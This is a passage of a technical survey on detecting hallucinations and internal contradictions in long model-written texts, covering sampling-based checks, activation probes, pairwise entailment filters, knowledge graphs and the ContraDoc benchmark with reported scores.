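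Choosing a cut-off is also harder than you would expect from the AUROC. For Llama 4's answers on science and geography, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.844. Accepting every claim would give about the same F1, because 73 percent of the claims were correct.

The "long" answers in this comparison averaged only 80 to 156 words. Two versions of a 20-page report may differ much more in what they cover, so a claim's absence from one version would be weaker evidence that it is false. The 400 questions cover subjects with especially long Wikipedia articles, and models may behave differently on obscure subjects.

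### Checking only the key facts

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reduce the number of new answers by asking only about names, dates, numbers and similar details. Their method, ConFactCheck, has five steps:

1. Tag the key facts in each sentence.
2. Write a question for each one.
3. Have a model answer the question once, with little or no randomness.
4. Have a model judge compare the answer with the original fact.
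5. If they match, check whether the model was confident in its answer.

In the paper's example, a text gives Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the dates but not "Argentina" or "World Cup". Step 5 uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If they are nearly equal, the method flags the fact even if the model's answer matches the text.

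ConFactCheck was compared with the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT on three sets of short questions, using two models for each. It won three of the six comparisons, lost two and tied one. On the GPT-3 passages, the only longer texts in the test, it scored 0.86 and 0.85, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and 0.90. ConFactCheck was faster on one of the question sets, taking about 9 seconds per answer compared with 12 or 13, and averaged 3.8 model calls, while SelfCheckGPT drew 20 samples. It would need more calls for a long report, which has many more key facts than a short answer.

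Choosing the key facts carefully made little difference. When Gupta and colleagues asked about random words instead of tagged names and numbers, the scores on short questions changed by at most 0.02. Step 5 mattered more, raising scores by 0.04 to 0.10 with Llama 3.1 but only 0.01 to 0.03 with Qwen 2.5.

One of the method's failure cases looks more like a correct detection. An answer correctly identified the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but said it dated from 1952, although it was built between 1871 and 1888. The method flagged the answer because of the date, but this counted as a false alarm since the answer key covered only the building's name.

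### Probes: reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it turns each token into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from them. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it calculates:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability. The probe can run while the model writes and flag a doubtful name as soon as it appears.

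Training a probe requires labels for individual tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, figures and citations, searched the web, and marked each item as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as hallucinated. Every token in an item took that item's label, and all other tokens were labeled as not hallucinated.

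Sometimes only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore gradually shifts towards rewarding the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a faulty phrase. In testing, too, a phrase's score is the highest score among its tokens.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also uses a small set of extra trained weights inside the model, a technique called LoRA.

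| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical questions came from a separate collection that Obeso and colleagues did not use for training. Because the training answers also covered medicine, the result shows that the probes work on new questions, but not that they work on a new subject. Probes transferred less well from short to long text. For a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

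The comparison may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each name or figure and sampled ten continuations, instead of writing questions. Farquhar and colleagues had avoided this method because continuations can drift to different topics, although this is less likely in the middle of a sentence.

The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. In a test with planted errors, the labelling caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. Details that Claude could neither confirm nor refute counted as hallucinated, so a probe can score well partly by recognising obscure facts, whether or not they are true.

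Even the stronger probe would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct details in long factual answers, it caught 72 percent of the hallucinated ones. At those rates, in a report with 200 names and figures, 10 of them false, it would catch about 7 of the false ones and wrongly flag 19 others. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

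### Asking the model about its own answer

A much simpler approach is to ask the model whether it made something up. Obeso and colleagues tried this with two Llama models. After each answer, they quoted a sentence from it and asked the model to say yes or no to whether that sentence contained a hallucination. They chose only sentences whose labelled details were either all supported or all hallucinated, which should have made the task easier.

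The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The larger model did better than the smaller one. Further training on this exact task helped only slightly, so poor prompting was probably not the main problem.

The Llama models are now old, but the February 2026 comparison gives similar figures for newer models, which rated each claim with a phrase from "no chance" to "almost certain". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 on biographies and 0.58 on science and geography. Comparing its claims with new answers gave 0.76 and 0.67.

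### Errors that leave no trace

All these methods depend on the model's signals differing between true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not suited to errors a model has learned consistently from its training data. If the misprint "62 percent" appeared in a press release that hundreds of websites copied, the model might repeat it every time with high confidence.

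Models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven datasets. For questions that produced a hallucination, they measured how often all the sampled answers fell into one group, making semantic entropy 0. The share ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 percent on summaries of invented financial texts.

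The highest figure probably overstates how often the answers agreed. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be nearly identical when only a number differs. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A version that used the degree of similarity, without sorting answers into groups, had an AUROC of 0.75, so the answers must have contained differences that the grouping hid.

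Token probabilities can sometimes reveal an error even when all the answers agree. Pawar and colleagues combined two signals into a score: how evenly the model spread probability over its likeliest tokens, and how much its confidence varied between answers. When all the answers agreed, the typical score was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21 and 56 percent of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the typical sound answer, meaning the model was confident in them.

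A model can also assign a higher probability to an error because it has already written it. Suppose the false figure of 380 patients appears in the first paragraph of a report and the model later writes "the results from the ... patients". It will probably write 380 again, because the number is now in its context. Continuations sampled from just before the repeated number would therefore agree even if the first 380 was a guess, and the probability of the repeated figure would be misleadingly high. A probe might detect the error where 380 first appears, but its readings at later mentions also depend on the earlier text.

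New answers to the original prompt avoid this problem because the model writes them without the report in its context. Separate questions also avoid it, as long as they don't contain the error. For example, "By how much did deaths fall among the 380 patients?" would put the wrong figure, 380, back into the context.

Probes that look for false names and figures can also miss errors in how real things relate. For example, a probe may miss the false claim that a senator opposed a treaty if the senator and the treaty both exist. The labels sometimes cover a whole false phrase of this kind, but most cover only a few words.

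### Access and computation

The table compares what each method needs to check an answer with about 25 claims in five sentences. The call counts are based on the set-ups described above.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | Probabilities from the writing model | Almost none |
| Linear probe | The model's activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |
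| Self-assessment | The writing model | One short call per claim or sentence |
| Claims against whole new answers | The original prompt and the writing model | 10 new answers, 1 call to split the text, 250 entailment comparisons |
| Graph of claims | The original prompt and the writing model | About 31 calls, 750 comparisons |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no version | The original prompt and the writing model | 20 new answers, 100 yes-or-no judgments |
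| ConFactCheck | A model that reveals its token probabilities | One question and answer per key fact, plus the judge |
| A question for each claim | The writing model | About 175 calls |

With five new answers instead of ten, comparing claims with whole answers takes six calls to a language model, plus a small entailment model. SAFE makes up to 13 calls per claim, so it could take 325 calls to check 25 claims. A user who has the original prompt can therefore use the comparison to decide, with few calls, which claims to search for first.

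Companies that sell access to their models often limit what users can see. GPT-5.4's interface gave Pawar and colleagues only the chosen token's probability, not those of the alternatives, so one of their two signals was always zero. Activations are normally available only to the developer or to users of open-weight models.

Many readers have neither the prompt nor the model that wrote the text. Anyone who doubted the KPMG report, for instance, had only the finished document. Such readers can still run the text through an open model and use that model's signals. Manakul and colleagues tried this with token probabilities, using LLaMA to check GPT-3's passages, and got noticeably worse results than with GPT-3's own probabilities. Probes lose much less performance when applied to another model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each on answers by the other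 four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers, and probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text. These probes may therefore depend more on the knowledge stored in the model that reads the text than on any trace of uncertainty left by the model that wrote it.

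## Comparing statements in pairs to find contradictions

To discover that a report gives 412 patients in its summary and 380 in an appendix, a program has to compare those two statements directly. Source checks, web searches and new answers instead compare the finished text with something outside it.

A direct way to find contradictions is to split the text into sentences or atomic claims, run an entailment model on every pair, and flag the pairs it labels contradictory. The six claims in the trial paragraph form 15 pairs, and only one pair, 412 against 380, is a contradiction. Flagging that pair tells an editor which two places to check.

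### How pairs multiply

A text of n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The table assumes that the entailment model wrongly flags 1 percent of compatible pairs.

| Statements | Pairs | False alarms at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 38 | 703 | 7 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1,248 |

Even a model that wrongly flags only 1 percent of pairs will produce about seven false alarms in a text of 38 sentences, which contains 703 pairs. If the text has one real contradiction and the model has an 80 percent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in ten will be correct. To average one false alarm in every ten texts of this length, the model could wrongly flag only about one pair in 7,000.

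Errors on individual pairs make a verdict on the whole text even less reliable. Song, Son and Lee (2025) point out in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* that a program which rejects a text because of any one flagged pair will reject a larger share of texts as they get longer. If the program wrongly flags 1 percent of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, only about one in 1,200 consistent 38-sentence texts would pass.

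### Why unrelated sentences look contradictory

Most pairs of statements in a report are largely unrelated, so an entailment model should label them neutral. Often it doesn't, because of how people labelled its training data. In one pair from a standard training set, the first sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labelled the pair a contradiction. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, which annotators for such datasets generally assume.

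In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else, and kept pairs that a widely used entailment model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. Only 66 of the 1,143 pairs were real contradictions. A model trained on five standard datasets caught 92 percent of them, but only 16 percent of its contradiction verdicts were correct. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model from 2023, caught 59 percent, and 37 percent of its contradiction verdicts were correct.

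In one of the pairs, a claim about coal in Wales appeared beside a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place, and the model labeled them a contradiction. A similar model had already misclassified these pairs, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary text. The weakness still matters for any report that covers more than one trial, company or year.

Newer model judges also report contradictions where there are none. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a judge flagged as conflicting 31 percent of pairs in which one text neither supported nor refuted the other, and 11 percent of pairs in which one supported the other. The judge's stated confidence didn't help identify the mistakes, because it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict verdict.

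### Choosing which pairs to compare

A filter can discard most pairs before they reach the entailment model or judge. For example, it can keep only pairs of statements about the same entity, period and quantity, such as two counts of patients enrolled in the same trial. If each of 38 statements matches five others in this way, 95 pairs remain instead of 703.

Filters also introduce errors. If "the trial" on one page and "the Oslo study" on another refer to the same study, a filter that matches names will drop the pair. A filter that treats "enrolled" and "treated" as the same quantity will keep pairs of figures that can both be right. Requiring matching dates excludes undated figures, but ignoring dates pairs this year's figure with last year's. The remaining pairs are also the hardest to judge because they are about nearly the same thing, so the false-alarm rate will probably be higher on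 them than on all pairs.

Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, tested a filter on workplace policies, which people write and revise at different times. One collection, from a local government body, has 1,755 clauses and about 1.5 million pairs. Their program narrows these down in five steps:

1. For each clause, a model writes a sentence explaining what it does and whom it covers. On its own, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing.
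2. The program uses embeddings to find the 50 most similar clauses.
3. A model invents a clause that would contradict the original. The program ranks the 50 by their similarity to both the original and the invented clause, and keeps the top 25. With duplicates removed, about 31,000 pairs remain.
4. A small model, GPT-5 mini, discards pairs with no plausible conflict, leaving 490.
5. A stronger model judges each remaining pair, with five clauses of surrounding text on either side of both.

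Step 3 is included because a contradictory clause may use quite different words from the original. For testing, the researchers wrote contradictory clauses and inserted them into the policies, creating 100 contradictions in the government collection and 50 in a collection from the University of South Florida.

| Stage or judge | Government: found | Government: false alarms | University: found | University: false alarms |
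|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 4 | 92 of 100 | 214 | 50 of 50 | 506 |
| Entailment model | 62 | 41 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

Adding the surrounding text removed most of the false alarms, but also removed five real contradictions in the government collection. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so a judge given only the rule may wrongly report a conflict with a clause elsewhere. The entailment model did worse than GPT-5.1 even though the filter had already chosen its pairs.

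The false-alarm counts make the results look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out pairs in which an inserted clause appeared with something other than its intended partner. These made up 184 of the 490 government pairs after step 4. Contradictions were much easier to find within one document than between documents. In the government collection, the judges found 82 to 94 percent of those within a document and 55 to 59 percent of those between documents.

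Of GPT-5.1's 24 misses in the government collection, the filter caused 8 and the judge 16. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the filter also caused fewer misses than the judge. It lost one of 211 conflicting passages, while the judge missed about a fifth of the conflicts that reached it. The judge typically missed conflicts between passages that were identical except for one name or number. It identified the difference but classified it as immaterial. This is a serious weakness for checking reports, where editors want to find errors such as a figure given as 412 in one place and 380 in another.

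The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's documents and two in a US federal personnel manual. One university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another names a different form for the same report. Sami and colleagues confirmed all five against the original documents.

Another way to reduce errors is to use two judges. *LegalWiz* (2025), which generates legal documents with contradictions in them, filters the sentence pairs and then combines an entailment model with a language model. Each gives a label (1 for contradiction, 0 otherwise) and a confidence p:

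score = (p₁ × label₁ + p₂ × label₂) ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

If the entailment model labels a pair of statements contradictory with confidence 0.9 and the language model labels it not contradictory with confidence 0.6, the score is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 always selects the label with the higher confidence, which is a poor rule if one model gives high confidence for every pair.

### Conflicts that no pair contains

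Some contradictions appear only when a program considers three or more statements together. In an example from Song, Son and Lee, one statement narrows a train's arrival time to 8 or 9 in the morning, a second rules out 8, and a third rules out 9. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) describes a related case, the conditional contradiction, where a third document makes two others conflict. Suppose a report states on page 2 that the trial's lead investigator spent all of 2023 in Oslo, and on page 30 that Dr Lee spent that year in Boston. These statements conflict only if Dr Lee was the lead investigator, which the report might mention on page 15.

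Checking every group of three is rarely practical. A text of 38 sentences has 8,436 such groups, and a report with 500 claims has more than 20 million. Song, Son and Lee instead trained a small model to give a whole set of statements one score, E, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. The training penalty for a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I is:

loss = max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

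The penalty disappears once the inconsistent set scores at least α higher than the consistent one. The researchers report better results than with GPT-4o, but their sets consist of short statements, many generated by logical rules. Finding the few statements that conflict in a long report is a much larger problem.

Contradictions that require arithmetic are hard to detect even when a single pair contains them. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes two claims about 122 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The first is that an antibody test changed from positive to negative in 13 patients and from negative to positive in 18. The second is that antibody levels stayed stable in 95.6 percent of patients. To see the conflict, a judge has to work out that at least 18 of the 122 patients changed, so at most about 85 percent could have stayed the same.

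When parts don't add up to their total, the conflict involves at least three figures, as with the trial of 412 patients that had groups of 250 and 190. A program could do the sum easily, but knowing which figures belong in it is hard. Survey answers of 45, 38 and 22 percent add up to 105, which is an error if people could choose only one answer but not if they could choose several.

Contradictions that arise naturally often depend on more than two sentences. For *eTracer* (2026), two researchers examined 24 contradictions that annotators had come across in cited documents, and agreed that 12 required information from several sentences. The sample is small, but it suggests that comparing isolated sentences could miss a large share of real contradictions.

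### Conflicts that disappear in context

Context can also remove an apparent contradiction. "The trial had 380 patients" and "The trial had 412 patients" are compatible if the first sentence comes from a paragraph about enrolment up to March and the second from one about the final total. "Deaths fell by 62 percent" and "Deaths fell by 12 percent" are compatible if the report attributes the first figure to the manufacturer and the second to the regulator. Splitting a text into very short claims makes these false alarms more likely, because the claims may omit the date or the speaker.

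Benchmark labels for contradictions can be doubtful. *No More Free Lunch* defines contradictory claims as ones that can't both be true. One of its pairs combines a statement that a meta-analysis found smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer with a statement that researchers have established a link between smoking and a higher risk of the same cancer. The conclusions conflict, but a report could accurately describe the meta-analysis and then explain that other evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

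### Wikipedia articles that contradict themselves

An early attempt to find contradictions in whole documents used the tags that Wikipedia editors add to self-contradictory articles. *WikiContradiction* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,105 tagged articles and, for each, a later version without the tag. The contradictions arose naturally, as in an article that gives a man's birthplace as Lakewood, Washington, in one sentence and Renton, Washington, in another.

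Their program turns each sentence into a vector and estimates the probability that any two sentences in the same paragraph contradict each other. It then classifies the article using the ten pairs most likely to contradict each other. With equal numbers of tagged and repaired articles, its F1 was 0.63, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. When only 10 percent of the articles were contradictory, it still found 62 percent of them, but its precision fell to 0.14, so about six of every seven articles it flagged were not contradictory.

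Comparing sentences only within paragraphs saves a lot of work, and in this test it did not reduce accuracy. But it would miss a contradiction between a report's summary and its appendix, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the program can fail on long documents for this reason.

The labels have problems too. A tag applies to a whole article or section, so it doesn't identify which two sentences the editor had in mind, and removing the tag doesn't prove that the new version is consistent. One tagged article, about Jacqueline Kennedy's pink suit, makes two statements that are compatible. It describes a long-standing question over whether the suit was a genuine Chanel, then adds that a number of sources thought it more likely a copy.

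The program's false alarms show the same difficulty with context. In an article about an early form of football, it flagged a contradiction between a sentence about players trying to pin down as many opponents as possible and a rule that no more than one player may attack an opponent. The two are compatible because a team can pin down many opponents while sending only one player against each.

### Making the model write a second sentence

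Mündler and colleagues avoid the search for pairs by having the model write a rival for each sentence. For the claim about hospitals, their method works like this:

1. Reduce the sentence to a subject, a predicate and an object: "the trial; ran at; nine hospitals".
2. Remove the object. Give the model the text that comes before the sentence, and ask for a next sentence that fills the gap and adds as little else as possible.
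3. Have a model judge explain whether the original and new sentences contradict each other, then answer yes or no.
4. If they do, have a model revise the original to remove the conflicting information, and repeat the check.

Removing the object keeps the two sentences on the same subject, whereas SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with whole new answers, which may not mention hospitals. The number of comparisons also grows only linearly with the length of the text. With one gap per sentence, 38 sentences need 38 comparisons instead of the 703 needed to compare every pair, although each prompt gets longer because it includes all the preceding text.

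In the ICLR 2024 version of their paper, Mündler and colleagues found contradictions for 17.7 percent of ChatGPT's sentences. A detector that used ChatGPT as the judge had an F1 score of about 80 percent. If its precision and recall were both 80 percent, then in a 100-sentence text with 18 contradicted sentences, it would catch about 14, miss 4 and wrongly flag 3 or 4 others.

The 17.7 percent figure measures how often two attempts at the same sentence conflict, and only one of those attempts is in the finished text. It doesn't measure how often sentences within a ChatGPT article contradict each other. If a report mentions nine hospitals once and the model writes "six hospitals" on its second attempt, the method flags the sentence, even though the report is consistent and nine may be the correct number.

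The method can also miss a real contradiction. Suppose the model rewrites the last sentence of the trial paragraph and again gives 380 patients. The two versions agree, so the method finds nothing, even though the first sentence gives 412. The judge would catch the error if the model instead copied 412 from the preceding text, but no step directly compares the first sentence with the last.

The method is closer to the sampling methods in the previous section than to a consistency check. It is mainly useful for finding guesses in the text, including where a search would fail. Online text was not enough to resolve 35.2 percent of the contradictions that Mündler and colleagues found for ChatGPT, but at least one of the two sentences in each pair had to be false.

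### Linking distant facts in a graph

A knowledge graph represents entities as points and the relations between them as links. In principle, this suits long texts, because every fact about a trial, for example, connects to the same point however many pages separate the facts. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a "hyper-relational" graph, which also keeps details such as dates and places. For example, it might store the fact "the trial; enrolled; 412 patients" with the qualifier "year: 2021". Each fact has its own point, linked to its entities and qualifiers.

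The method has five steps:

1. Have the model answer the original prompt five more times.
2. Extract the facts from the original answer and from each new one, and build a graph for each answer.
3. Calculate a vector for every fact, mixing in information from facts that share its entities or qualifiers.
4. Match facts in the original with facts in the new answers. Two facts match if they have the same subject, similar relations and at least one type of qualifier in common.
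5. Score each matched fact by the similarity of its object and qualifiers to those in the new answers, and flag sentences whose facts score too low.

A language model checks unmatched facts by turning them into a question with the subject hidden, such as "Which city has a long history, has the Eiffel Tower and is the capital of France?" If the answer isn't Paris, one of the facts may be wrong. Li and colleagues took this method from an earlier graph-based detector, described in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

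The method therefore compares the original answer with five other answers. Links within the original affect the vectors, but the method never tests whether two facts in the same text conflict. If the original gives both 412 and 380, the method compares each figure with the new answers separately. The scoring may also penalize wrong numbers too little, since it measures vector similarity, as BERTScore does.

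Li and colleagues tested the method on 300 long encyclopedia-style articles, which averaged 644 tokens. These are its sentence-level F1 scores, with the earlier graph method for comparison:

| Test set | New graph method | Earlier graph method |
|---|---|---|
| Long articles | 72.4 | 66.2 |
| The GPT-3 passages used for SelfCheckGPT | 84.3 | 74.4 |
| Long answers to questions | 96.9 | 93.1 |

The advantage was largest for errors connected to distant facts, where F1 was 77.5 compared with 67.2. For errors with no such connection, the two methods tied at 62.0. This fits the idea that links between distant facts help, but Li and colleagues measured the distances in their own method's graphs, so the categories may favour that method.

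A bigger problem is that the graph method was less accurate on long articles than a program that flagged every sentence would be. Annotators judged 91 percent of the sentences in these articles non-factual, so flagging them all would give an accuracy of about 91 percent, compared with the graph method's 74.3 percent. The researchers also chose each method's cut-off to maximise its score on the test data, which makes all the scores higher than they would be on new text.

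A graph could still serve as a filter for contradictions within one text. Both enrolment figures would connect to the same point, "the trial", through the same relation, "enrolled", and a judge could then compare them in context. Li and colleagues did not test this use, and it would depend on extracting the facts correctly. If the program gave "the trial" and "the Oslo study" separate points, the filter would not pair the two figures.

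## Reading the whole text for contradictions

Comparing statements in pairs takes a splitter, a filter and a judge. A simpler approach is to give a model the full text and ask whether it contradicts itself and, if so, where. One prompt replaces thousands of comparisons. The prompt also includes the dates and attributions surrounding each statement, and the model can in principle find three statements that conflict only when taken together. But nothing directs the model to compare distant statements, such as one that gives a figure as 412 on page 2 and another that gives it as 380 on page 30.

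### The ContraDoc test

The main test of this approach is ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), which has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. The documents are news stories, Wikipedia articles and summaries of fiction, between 100 and 2,200 tokens long. In one of them, as in the trial paragraph, two sentences give different numbers of patients.

The researchers planted the contradictions in four steps:

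1. GPT-4 picked statements from a document and wrote a contradiction of each.
2. A program either inserted the contradiction and kept the original statement, or replaced the original with it. The final set has 178 insertions and 271 replacements.
3. The program discarded versions that had become noticeably less fluent.
4. Two annotators checked each document and recorded the type of contradiction and how far apart the conflicting passages were.

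In 73 documents the conflict is within one sentence, in 220 the conflicting passages are up to four sentences apart, and in 155 they are further apart.

Li, Raheja and Kumar gave models three tasks:

- Answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the document contradicts itself.
- List the five sentences most likely to show the contradiction, knowing that there is one.
- Answer "yes" or "no" and, if "yes", quote the contradictory sentences.

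GPT-4 caught only 8 percent of the contradictions when it answered just yes or no, and 39 percent when it also had to quote evidence. It still gave its verdict before the quotations, so the improvement can't have come from finding the evidence first. The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered a lot.

On the five-sentence task, GPT-4's list included the planted sentence 70 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for random choices. Being allowed five choices makes the task easier, but the result suggests that GPT-4 could often find a contradiction it would not have reported unprompted. When the prompt quoted one of the two conflicting sentences, GPT-4 found the other in 77 percent of cases. An editor could therefore ask a model, for each main figure in a report, whether anything else in the report conflicts with it.

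People also did the third task, on 75 documents with a contradiction and 75 without. One person read each document.

| Reader | Contradictions caught | Caught with the right sentence quoted | Sound documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 11% | 31% |

The human readers scored low mostly because they missed the contradictions. The annotators who had approved the documents saw the relevant statements highlighted, but these readers had to search for them, and people often miss contradictions as they read.

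### Which contradictions are easier to find

The table gives GPT-4's results on the five-sentence task by type. A document can have more than one type.

| Type | Original statement | Contradiction | Documents | GPT-4 located it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All donors are aged 20 to 45 | Lisa, a donor, is 70 | 65 | 88% |
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney | Zully never donated her kidney | 87 | 85% |
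| Content | She donated it to a stranger | She donated it to a close friend | 288 | 75% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married | Jane is Tom's sister | 25 | 72% |
| Factual | A road is in New York | The road is in California | 54 | 67% |
| Opinion | A doctor praised the project | The doctor disliked it | 101 | 61% |
| Causal | I slam the door | After that, the door opens | 36 | 56% |
| Emotion | Rescuers searched worriedly | Rescuers searched happily | 86 | 50% |

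This is encouraging for checking reports, where wrong numbers matter more than emotional contradictions. Stories were harder than Wikipedia articles, at 62 percent compared with 82 percent, probably in part because 40 percent of the stories had an emotional contradiction, compared with about 5 percent of the Wikipedia articles.

GPT-4 located contradictions more often when the conflicting statements were farther apart. It located 89 percent of those more than four sentences apart, 63 percent of the closer ones and 51 percent of those within a single sentence. Li, Raheja and Kumar had expected the reverse. They suggest that the type of contradiction matters more than the distance, and that the types were unevenly spread across distances. Longer documents were no harder than shorter ones. However, even the longest is only a few pages, so these results don't show that a model would notice a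 contradiction between a summary and an appendix 50 pages later.

### GPT-6 Sol and the doubtful labels

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 77.7 percent on ContraDoc. Sol missed 31 percent of the contradictions and flagged 13 percent of the documents that had none. At those rates, if 10 of 100 reports contradicted themselves, Sol would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 90.

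Sol does far better than GPT-4 did, but it seems a surprisingly weak result for a model of its generation. The breakdown helps to explain it:

| Contradictory documents | Number | Sol caught |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction inserted, original kept | 178 | 93% |
| Original replaced | 271 | 53% |
| Negation or number | 63 | 90% |
| Content or fact | 306 | 71% |
| Opinion or emotion | 58 | 40% |

More than 90 percent of the errors Sol missed were replacements. An insertion leaves two openly conflicting statements in the document. A replacement removes the original statement, so the document contradicts itself only if the new statement conflicts with something else in the text. Sometimes that conflict will be indirect, and sometimes there may be none.

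The checking procedure could have let through some cases of the second kind. Annotators saw the original statement beside its replacement and first judged whether the two contradicted each other. A replacement could contradict the original even if the finished document was consistent. Annotators also judged the whole document and recorded how near the evidence was. These checks should have caught many such cases, but perhaps not all.

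Some types of contradiction are doubtful by definition. Li, Raheja and Kumar describe a "factual" contradiction as one that takes outside knowledge to confirm. A document that mentions a road once and puts it in the wrong state contains a factual error, but Sol's instructions said that a factual error alone did not count as an inconsistency. Emotional conflicts are often weak too, since a character can be worried in one sentence and cheerful in the next.

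Doubtful labels probably don't explain all of Sol's misses. Sol missed the contradictions in about 35 of the 58 documents in the opinion and emotion group. Even if all 35 labels were wrong, it would still have missed about a quarter of the remaining contradictions. If every replacement were excluded, its balanced accuracy would be about 90 percent, but that figure overstates its ability because insertions are the easiest contradictions to find.

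Some of the false alarms may also be real contradictions. Most sound documents are presumably ordinary articles and summaries that the researchers assumed were consistent, but real articles sometimes contradict themselves.

Another benchmark also suggests that hard items are often mislabelled. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations, planted a flaw such as a self-contradiction in one of each pair, and rated each pair's difficulty by how well 21 judges did on it. The researchers inspected 120 pairs and found problems with 17, mostly among the hardest. They now drop the hardest 5 percent from the benchmark. Nobody has published a similar recheck of the ContraDoc documents that Sol missed.

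### Contradictions without the surrounding text

Current models can find contradictions very reliably when they don't have to search for the relevant statements. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of positions on an invented map that could not all be right. For example, A might be 5 units east of B, B 3 units east of C, and C 2 units east of A. The researchers asked the models where one place lay relative to another and let them answer that the information was inconsistent.

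| Model | Contradictions recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

GPT-4o usually answered the question as though nothing were wrong. The o-series models, which reason at length before answering, almost always recognised the contradiction. All 380 test items were contradictory, though, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100 percent. The items may also have been very similar, since the researchers' artificial map had 20 places, which form 380 ordered pairs.

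Still, o4-mini's result suggests that logic is no longer the main obstacle. In a report, a model must also pick out the few statements that matter and work out whether they refer to the same trial, date and group of patients.

### Why a correct "yes" is not enough

A model can correctly say that a document contradicts itself without finding the contradiction. On ContraDoc's third task, Llama 2 answered "yes" for 95 percent of the contradictory documents and about 98 percent of the sound ones, so its answers did not separate the two groups. When it correctly said "yes", it quoted the planted sentence only 14.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 said "yes" much less often but quoted the right sentence in 93 percent of those cases.

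If a model correctly reports a contradiction but cites the wrong two sentences, an editor will check them, find nothing and probably dismiss the warning. RankJudge guards against this by giving a judge credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. Sol's result on ContraDoc lacks this safeguard because the prompt asked for a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. Some of the detections counted as correct may therefore have been lucky guesses or responses to something else in the text.

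Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, use three measures of evidence. Let E be the set of sentences that a correct answer should quote and Q the set that the model quotes:

Evidence hit = 1 if Q contains every sentence in E, otherwise 0

Evidence precision = |E ∩ Q| ÷ |Q|

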